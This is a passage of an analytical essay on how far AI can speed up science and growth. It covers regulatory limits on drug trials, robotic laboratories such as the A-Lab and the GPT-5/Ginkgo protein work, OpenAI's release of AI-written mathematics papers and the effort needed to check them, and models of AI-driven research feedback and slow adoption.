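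The draft guidance on accepting one late-stage trial involves a bigger change in evidence. The FDA had traditionally asked for two. A trial with the usual 5% threshold has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a drug that does nothing, since half of the false alarms point in the other direction. Two independent trials would both make that mistake about once in 1,600 attempts. Suppose that companies test 100 drugs, and that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works:

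| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | Two | 49 | 0.03 |
| 60 of 100 | One | 54 | 1 |
| 20 of 100 | Two | 16 | 0.05 |
| 20 of 100 | One | 18 | 2 |

When most candidates are good, requiring a single trial lets through five additional effective drugs for every useless one. When only 20 in 100 candidates work, one in ten drugs approved after a single trial is useless. The case for requiring one trial therefore depends on how well companies choose drugs before Phase 3. Regulators could safely require less evidence if AI improves that choice, but the second trial will be more valuable than before if AI mainly produces more drugs aimed at unproven targets.

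The other evidence that the guidance requires, such as data on how the drug acts, is meant to reduce this risk. The revised draft explains when one trial can be enough in more detail than the 2019 version, according to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). Companies often run their two large trials side by side, so dropping one would reduce spending and the number of patients needed more than it would save time. More drugs could still enter Phase 3, because patients who would have filled the second trial could join a trial of another drug.

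In September 2026 the FDA also replaced many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a category that includes tests on human cells and computer models. The change is due to take effect on 4 February 2027 and imposes no new testing requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). The agency expects animal studies to remain important for detecting harm that arises from several organs acting together, which cells in a dish may not reveal.

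### Time that no rule can remove

If regulators had required nothing between the selection of rentosertib and its first human dose, and nothing after Phase 3, the drug's development would have taken 113 months instead of 133, a speed-up of 1.18 times. Patients would still need about 15 months of treatment in Phases 2a and 3 under any rules.

Regulators could save far more time by not requiring Phase 3. Without that trial and the 25-month gap before it, rentosertib's path would be almost twice as fast, at 69 months. But China would then have to approve the drug based only on a small Phase 2a trial.

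Regulators can also let patients have a drug while researchers are still studying it, as the plausible mechanism pathway would. Patients benefit sooner, but it takes just as long to learn whether the drug is safe and whether its effects last. Some answers about KJ's treatment will take years, because doctors can't see how it has affected his development until he grows up.

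## Robotic laboratories for materials and biology

Laboratory research doesn't need patients, so it should be easier to speed up than clinical trials. In autonomous laboratories, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Optimists expect these laboratories to remove the bottleneck in laboratory research by working around the clock on many samples at once.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

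*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes powders such as oxides and phosphates. The team gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and unlikely to react with air.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, based on those used to make similar compounds. Another model proposed the furnace temperature. Robotic arms mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from how its atoms scatter X-rays. Software then estimated how much of the sample was the target.

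If none of the recipes produced a sample that was more than half target material, an algorithm chose new starting powders using calculated reaction energies and the reactions the laboratory had already observed. One compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen formed poorly at first because the powders turned into two very stable intermediates that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate and raised the yield by about 70%.

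The paper originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Critics, including Josh Leeman and colleagues in a 2024 *PRX Energy* article, doubted that the compounds were new and that the X-ray data could show which compounds the robots had made.

The two doubts are connected. The database lists compounds as ordered, with each metal in its own place in the crystal. In a real sample, two similar metals may share those places at random, and the X-ray pattern can look much the same. Software that searches for the ordered compound may then report a new material when the furnace has produced a known, disordered one.

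In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the compounds were new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers checked the work. The team removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. The correction also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

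The correction leaves the robotics results largely intact. Making 36 of 57 listed compounds in 17 days is fast, even if some were already known. But the dispute over what the robots had made lasted more than two years. Interpreting the measurements was a bottleneck, and faster robots would not have relieved it.

### Millions of predicted crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME system has predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Outside researchers have made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025). Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this ratio is not a success rate.

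The A-Lab tried to synthesize 57 target compounds in 17 days, which is about 1,200 a year. At that pace it would need roughly 1,800 years to try all of GNoME's predictions, but nobody needs all of them. A battery company might narrow the list to 10,000 promising compounds, which ten such laboratories could try in less than a year.

The choice of compounds for that list matters more than the robots' speed, and the A-Lab's results give some reason for caution about that choice. Across its 57 targets, a compound's calculated stability did not clearly predict whether the robots could make it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of these compounds by grinding up the product by hand and heating it to a higher temperature, steps that were not available to the software.

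In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the published literature is a poor guide to such problems because chemists rarely publish their failures. They cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions than experienced chemists. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, puts the success rates at 89% for the model and 78% for the chemists. An autonomous laboratory records every failure, so its data could be more useful for training the next model than its successes alone would suggest.

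### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory

The most detailed recent account comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. They used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a method of making proteins without living cells. Researchers break bacteria open, keep the protein-making machinery (called lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids and an energy source. The method is fast, but the ingredients are expensive and interact in ways that are hard to predict.

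In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design each round of experiments on plates of 384 tiny wells, each holding a 20-microlitre reaction. A program rejected any design that the machines could not run. Robots dispensed the ingredients, normally kept the plates warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 then used the results to write notes on its findings and design the next round.

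In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published one.

GPT-5's search probably saved less than that. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the published mixture's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure gave every reaction a sixth less lysate and two-fifths less DNA than that mixture used. If the new mixture had used the published amounts of both and yielded the same, it would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24%.

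People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. After the first plates gave erratic results, the staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more precisely. They bought additional ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they improved the lysate and changed the DNA.

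The largest gain came in the fourth round. By then GPT-5 also had internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and a preprint describing the published mixture. These changes were made at about the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had basic flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well containing nothing but two sugars.

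It is uncertain how far the result carries over to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a second test detected nine. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it has demonstrated the savings for only one protein in one system, and that the work still needed experienced operators.

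### Other laboratories opened or reported in 2026

Anthropic has built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). The company wants its Claude models to direct robots through experiments with little human help, but says human oversight is essential for safety. It also uses outside laboratories and does not currently plan to run clinical trials. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said that using AI to do laboratory work was in its "very early innings", and that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for a while.

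In August, Anthropic published a standard that lets AI systems control laboratory equipment. The company says its models can run microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines at the same time and sometimes recover from equipment errors, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Anthropic открыла собственную биолабораторию и хочет научить Claude управлять роботами*.

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes further in removing people from routine work. Its system, AutoDNA, uses AI agents to plan and run DNA experiments from a single typed request on more than 20 types of equipment. People only restock the chemicals and service the machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). AutoDNA matched the yields that experts get when they make DNA with enzymes, and finished several procedures 3.2 times faster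 by running them at once, a useful gain but well short of tenfold.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software produced 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect yeast. The researchers chose some involving five of the amino acids, and robots tested them, according to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* in The Brighter Side of News. People still did some of the physical work.

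These examples are relevant to the share of human research tasks that machines can take over, an important quantity in Jones's model. Robots now handle a large part of the routine bench work in a few well-equipped laboratories. People still do most of the preparation and repairs, though some do it remotely. The headline of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes this arrangement.

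### Batch size and number of rounds

A laboratory that takes two days to make, measure and analyse its samples can complete about 180 rounds a year. Testing 10,000 samples per round instead of 100 raises its annual total from 18,000 to 1.8 million, but it still has only about 180 chances to learn from one round before choosing the next experiments.

Whether the extra samples can make up for fewer rounds of testing depends on the problem. Suppose that only one of 10,000 untested compounds works and nothing suggests which. Each test rules out one compound, so only the number of tests matters. A laboratory that tests 100 at a time needs about 50 rounds on average, while one that tests all 10,000 together needs one.

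Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest concentration of an additive that stops a reaction, to within 0.1 units, and knows it lies between 0 and 1,000 units. Testing 10,000 samples at once would take one round. With 100 samples per round, the chemist needs two rounds, the first with samples about 10 units apart to find the gap that contains the answer, and the second with samples about 0.1 units apart within that gap. In general, *R* rounds of *k* samples divide the range into (*k* + 1)^*R* parts, so the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of rounds but only polynomially with the batch size.

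| Samples per round | Time to find the concentration | Average time to find the one compound that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 days | 27 years |
| 100 | 4 days | About 100 days |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 2 days |

Increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 samples makes the search for the compound about 50 times faster, but the search for the concentration only twice as fast. Finding the concentration also takes 50 times as many samples with the larger batch.

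Most real searches fall between these extremes. In the A-Lab, 30 of the 36 compounds came from the first recipes, which the software could have chosen all at once. The other six came only after the software had learned from failures. For those targets, a bigger first batch would have produced most of the compounds.

Extra samples are least useful when researchers don't yet know what to test. The first round of the Ginkgo project used 146 plates, and the fourth used only 48 but produced much better mixtures. Testing more wells in the first round would not have fixed the lysate or revealed the effect of ingredients that Ginkgo did not yet have. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) calls today's best autonomous chemistry laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can test only the ideas that their equipment allows. He thinks success should be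 measured by how much faster researchers learn, not by how many experiments they run.

Large batches also reduce the effect of measurement error. GPT-5's plates included four copies of each mixture. If a typical measurement is off by 17%, the average of four is off by about half as much. A laboratory with only one sample per round might spend several rounds following up a result that was good only by chance.

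Some materials allow shorter rounds of experiments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, an Arabic-language article, describes PoLARIS, an American system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. The system makes each sample in a tiny droplet flowing through a tube, measures it immediately and uses the result to choose the next recipe.

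Ginkgo's last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although the reaction normally took only 20 hours. Most of the time went to other work, such as designing and queueing plates, preparing reagents and analysing results. If the company could complete a round in two days, it could run ten times as many in the same period without any change in the biology. Much of the limit on the laboratory's speed in this project came from how the work was organised, so there is room for the improvement that optimists predict.

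That is not true of every experiment. Mice still have to age, and some molecules take chemists months or years to make, as Coley points out. Bisht and colleagues note that calculating a material's stability takes hours, while trying to make it can take months. A laboratory that needs three months per round gets 40 rounds in a decade, however many samples it handles in each.

### From a good sample to a product

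The A-Lab produced several grams of each powder, which is enough to start testing a device. But its robots only identified the compounds and did not measure whether they were useful. Many of the samples also contained impurities. A manufacturer would need to find a recipe that gives a pure product before starting scale-up and qualification.

Bisht and colleagues use solid battery electrolytes to show what can go wrong when AI optimises for a single property. These materials carry lithium ions between the electrodes and could replace the flammable liquids in today's batteries. AI systems can search for materials that conduct ions well, because conductivity is relatively easy to measure and predict. But a battery also needs a material that is stable where it touches the electrodes and can be manufactured in volume. Software that optimises only for conductivity may produce a long list of excellent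 conductors that battery makers cannot use.

Even a small change in scale can change the results. Ginkgo's cheapest mixture yielded about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the plates the robots used, probably because the plates let in less oxygen. The record cost of $422 comes from the tube tests, which people ran by hand. Another mixture did slightly worse in the tubes, but in the plates it produced more than twice as much as the cheapest one, so the best choice depends on the equipment. A factory tank would change the conditions again.

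Some products can still reach the market quickly. Ginkgo Bioworks was already selling the improved mixture when it announced the results. The buyers are laboratories, which can test the product themselves in a day or two, and the mixture needs no medical approval.

Computer chips show how slow manufacturing limits progress even when design is almost entirely digital. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, reports that AI can now arrange and connect the parts of a chip in hours instead of months. Factories still have to make the chip, and engineers have to test how many copies work and how long they last. Production alone takes weeks to months per design because factories build each chip in many layers and have to finish one layer before starting the next.

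Suppose that a chip's layout, fabrication and testing each take three months. If AI reduced layout to a few hours, a new design would take six months instead of nine, which is 1.5 times as fast. Factories can put many different designs on the same silicon wafer, so a company could test 100 variants at once. But it would still get only about two rounds a year, or four if it started each new design before it finished testing the previous one.

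Chip companies manage with so few rounds because they simulate a design thoroughly before they make it. Engineers understand circuits well enough for the simulations to be reliable, and a failed design costs so much that the effort is worthwhile. Materials researchers and biologists can't yet rely on simulation as much, so a long wait for each physical result is a much more serious problem for them.

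### Building more laboratories

Optimists argue that if AI can run one laboratory, it can help to build thousands more. In 2026 a team at the University of Toronto tested a small version of this idea. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that identify which abilities a laboratory lacks for a new experiment, then develop them. The agents build a computer model of the equipment from photographs and documents, write the control software, and practise the robots' movements in simulation. People set the goals and approve the plans before any equipment moves.

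The agents set up an experiment that made quantum dots, tiny particles that glow when light hits them, in 96 wells. The experiment took 19 robotic stages and eight hours of heating at 60°C. For one delicate step, the robot positioned itself by touch because its camera was not accurate enough. The project matters because specialist engineers usually have to do this kind of setup for each new experiment. But the team has not yet shown that reusing the robots' skills in later experiments saves much labour.

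If the number of autonomous laboratories doubled every year, there would be about 1,000 times as many after ten years, and they could study about 1,000 times as many questions. They would help much less if they all worked on one question that needs many rounds of experiments. In the additive example, testing 100,000 samples per round instead of 100 saves only one round.

Money and materials limit how quickly robotic laboratories could expand. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which built GNoME, expect physical tests to remain expensive unless governments or companies invest heavily in facilities. Without that investment, they argue, generating ideas faster will only move the backlog to the laboratory. Some experiments need rare-earth elements that come from a few countries, and others need particle accelerators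 that take years to build. Many kinds of laboratory work also need custom robots that nobody has designed yet.

Smith and colleagues say that reagents and supplies, not staff, account for most of an autonomous laboratory's cost. That may be true of day-to-day running, but their paper has more than 40 authors from Ginkgo, and setting up and improving the system took skilled people. If each new kind of experiment needs a similar effort, the number of laboratories will grow only as fast as companies can train or hire skilled staff. The Toronto project tries to remove this limit, so its later results will be important.

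Safety concerns could also limit the growth of robotic laboratories. A laboratory that carries out any DNA experiment on request could help someone make a dangerous virus. OpenAI says its results may have biosecurity implications that it has to assess. Companies that require human approval will need more reviewers as they add laboratories, unless they can safely approve whole classes of experiments at once.

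New ways of measuring can do more for a field than adding robots that repeat the old procedure. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, largely because engineers found ways to read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. Ding describes a similar advance for proteins, a method that produced about 776,000 measurements of how stably they fold.

In drug development, by contrast, the inflation-adjusted cost of each new approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a pattern known as Eroom's law, according to Tomašev and colleagues. Over the same decades, chemists gained machines that could screen compounds far faster. Faster laboratory work evidently did not offset the rising cost of trials and the growing difficulty of improving on existing drugs.

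Tomašev and colleagues also warn that better laboratories could make it harder to recruit patients for trials. If AI designs treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, fewer people will be eligible for each trial. For a disease with 10,000 willing patients, researchers can easily fill a 400-person trial of a drug that suits all of them. If they divide the same patients among 50 tailored drugs, each drug has only 200 candidates and would need a considerably larger effect than the general drug for a trial to detect it.

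## Mathematics and software: research with no physical test

In mathematics, a researcher can propose and check a result on a computer, without clinical trials or physical experiments. Jones expected AI to multiply progress most in fields like this, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI companies announced enough mathematical results in 2026 to test that expectation early and to see which delays remain when no physical experiments are needed.

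### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If every manuscript took three hours, 100 copies of the system could have produced all 722 in about a day.

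Some of the claims concern famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

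Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. That figure is rough because the families may not match the problems one to one, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model can solve most hard problems of some kind or only found the easy ones on a long list. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that the research organisation compiled partly so that people could count AI's successes against a fixed total.

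OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### Checking the proofs

OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372, and people have to check the other 216 or so by reading them.

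A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The withdrawals amount to less than half a percent of the 722 papers, but they reflect only mistakes found within a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

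Reading the papers is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

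Suppose a specialist needs two working weeks, or 80 hours, to check one result. Checking the 216 results without a Lean version would then take one person more than eight years, while the model needed about 650 hours of computing to produce them. Fifty specialists could finish in about nine weeks, but few people are qualified to judge any one of these problems, and they have their own research to do.

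Mathematicians also disagree about whether a correct proof that nobody understands is progress. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release began "a new era". The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denies that the release advanced the subject and wants research to centre on human understanding, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted says its involvement doesn't validate the results and calls publication only a first step. The speed-up in 2026 will look enormous if measured by the number of proven statements, but much smaller if measured by what mathematicians have learned.

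### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that it proves what the paper claims.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for an answer. OpenAI says its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write it in Lean and check it, according to Mediafax. Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Outsiders took several times as long to find the mismatch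 as OpenAI's agents had spent on both the proof and its Lean check.

The institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and will review the proof at length. It is also unclear how much the agents did by themselves. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

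OpenAI's next major claim took even longer to reach outside readers. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the basis of modern particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, which is highly critical of OpenAI, reports that outside assessments of the main part mostly checked whether the Lean version matched the written claims, and that assessments of two other parts were very incomplete.

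Judging a written mathematical paper is laborious and error-prone even for people, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI avoids much of this work by choosing open problems whose solutions a program can check automatically. But such problems may be unrepresentative, since many important questions require an argument that a simple program can't grade.

### The table of record graphs

A program can check proposed solutions to the degree-diameter problem. The task is to build a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with as many points as possible, given limits on how many lines may meet at a point and how many steps it may take to get from any point to any other. If the limits are three lines and two steps, a point has at most three neighbours, each of which leads to at most two new points. The graph can therefore have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points, and a known graph reaches this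 limit. The same count gives an upper limit for larger cases, but the best known graphs usually fall well short of it.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports on a public table of the largest known graphs for 126 combinations of two limits, the number of lines at each point and the greatest distance between any two points. Anyone who finds a larger graph can prove it by having a computer check both limits. Between the start of 2026 and 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 entries. Documented replacements rose abruptly that year, as AI systems for this kind of search were spreading.

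As DeBardeleben acknowledges, the table doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. Earlier updates are also incompletely documented. More people may have taken an interest, or someone may have found a construction that improves many entries at once. The 192 replacements average 2.4 per changed entry, so many of them beat records set earlier the same year. Some may have added only a few points to the previous graph. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to know who found each record, how they found it, and how much computing they used compared with earlier years.

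A new record may also matter little in practice. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, but it saved only one multiplication.

### DeBardeleben's scarcity inversion

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that if AI did nearly all of science's computer work better, faster and more cheaply than people, reasoning would become abundant and four other things would be scarce: selection of the questions that deserve attention, physical access to instruments and samples, validation of what the evidence supports, and accountable institutions to decide whether to act on it. He calls this shift the "scarcity inversion".

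He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room to measure only two. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, researchers would still measure two. More reasoning would help only by improving the choice of those two or by freeing up time on the instrument.

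DeBardeleben argues that capable AI won't make all choosing and checking easy, even if both are forms of reasoning, because some tasks need things that reasoning can't supply. A model has no access to the result of a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from institutions. AI can improve the analysis behind a decision, but a person or institution still has to be responsible if it goes wrong.

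This reply works well for physical access and accountability, but much less well for selection and validation. Checking a mathematical proof needs no measurement, so by DeBardeleben's own reasoning it should become easy as AI improves. Agents already write the Lean versions, and OpenAI says it will add more as it obtains them. The backlog of unread proofs in late 2026 may therefore be temporary. People would still have to confirm that the Lean statements match the intended claims, but that usually takes far less work than checking a whole proof.

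Selection may improve more slowly. DeBardeleben describes a recent test in which AI ranked scientific hypotheses. The better of two methods was still far from reliable, even though the hypotheses came from already published papers. He also warns that all the projects in a programme can look sensible yet share one mistaken assumption, so laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the programme wrong.

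Oettl cites a related study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others, so AI may not have caused either result. Still, tools that work best where data are already plentiful could plausibly narrow the range of topics.

Accountability is partly a choice, since regulators could let software approve routine experiments or low-risk trials and take the blame for its mistakes. DeBardeleben himself expects agents to run some low-risk work alone, with more freedom as evidence about their reliability grows. His employer, a national laboratory, benefits from the argument because such laboratories own rare instruments and data. But he admits they have no such advantage on problems that need only a computer and public information.

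### Progress through software and AI research

Even if trials and factories limit medicine and materials, AI might still transform the world through fields that don't depend on them. Oettl points to software as the obvious candidate, because programs are both written and tested digitally. AI can write code, run it and correct it thousands of times.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an artificial agent that searched for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital field and 100 in a physical one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished after 9.4 units in the digital field and 902 in the physical one. The gap of about 95 times mostly follows from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long, but the simulation is still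 useful because it shows that even perfect choice of hypotheses could not remove the wait for the tests.

Better software alone has a limited effect on the economy because, as Jones explains, the sectors that don't improve hold back the total. But AI research is also software work, and better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to figures DeBardeleben cites. The number of experiments per researcher, counting only those who ran any, had also reached a record. He notes that growth in the company's computing power may explain part of the rise, and that more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress.

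Whether such a feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on two quantities. Let *A* be the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a fixed set of chips. Suppose that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*E*^*a* / *A*^*b*

where *E* is research effort, *a* is how much extra effort helps, and *b* is how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on those chips, the effort *E* grows in step with *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress keeps speeding up. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer and progress slows down. Modest changes in two numbers that are hard to measure therefore reverse the forecast.

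The formula also leaves out experiments. AI researchers usually have to train and test a model to find out whether an idea works, and this requires chips. If reasoning and experiments each make up half of the work and combine by the harmonic mean, infinitely fast reasoning would only double the pace on the same chips. More efficient software would allow a larger speedup by letting those chips run more experiments. But if the important experiments need ever larger models, the companies will have to wait for more chips. AI research is still much less exposed to physical delays than medicine is.

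### Automating ordinary work

AI could also transform the economy without much new science. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, not from research. An AI system that does accounts or answers customers' questions adds to output without a clinical trial or a new material. If they are right, a cap on drug development would leave most of AI's economic effect intact.

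The possible size of that effect depends on physical work, though. If AI did half of the economy's tasks at no cost and people did the other half as they do now, output would double, assuming a harmonic mean. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved into the remaining tasks, output could rise fourfold. Spread over ten years, a doubling means growth of about 7% a year and a fourfold rise about 15%, compared with perhaps 2% in a rich country today. Both would be extraordinary, but neither reaches the tenfold rise in growth that many forecasters call transformative. To reach that, AI would also have to do much of the physical work, which requires capable robots and factories to build them.

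Such growth would also do little to provide some of the things people most want from research. An economy growing 15% a year could afford better care and many more trials, but a patient with lung fibrosis would still need a drug that works.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about all these routes. In 2025 they argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and organisations need time to adapt. In their view, laws, habits and the need for safety slow ordinary work as well as medicine.

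Oettl cites the economist Paul David's finding that the productivity gains from electricity came 30 to 40 years after the technology. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout, in which belts from a central shaft drove every machine. They gained little until they built new single-storey factories with a motor for each machine. Many companies now add AI to their existing procedures in the same way, and Oettl expects the larger gains to come when they reorganise the work.

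Slow adoption could keep the economic change from being transformative even if AI eventually did everything its developers promise. If AI raised output tenfold over ten years, the economy would grow by about 26% a year, but if the same increase took 40 years, it would grow by about 6% a year. A fixed delay in drug trials would postpone a jump in approvals without making it smaller. But when companies adopt a technology at different times, the gains are spread out and annual growth is lower.

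The electricity example may be too pessimistic for AI, because companies can start using software without putting up new buildings. AI developers also don't need anyone's permission to use their own models to write code or prove theorems, as OpenAI's release showed. Hospitals, courts and power companies can't use AI as freely, because their mistakes can hurt people who had no say in the decision.
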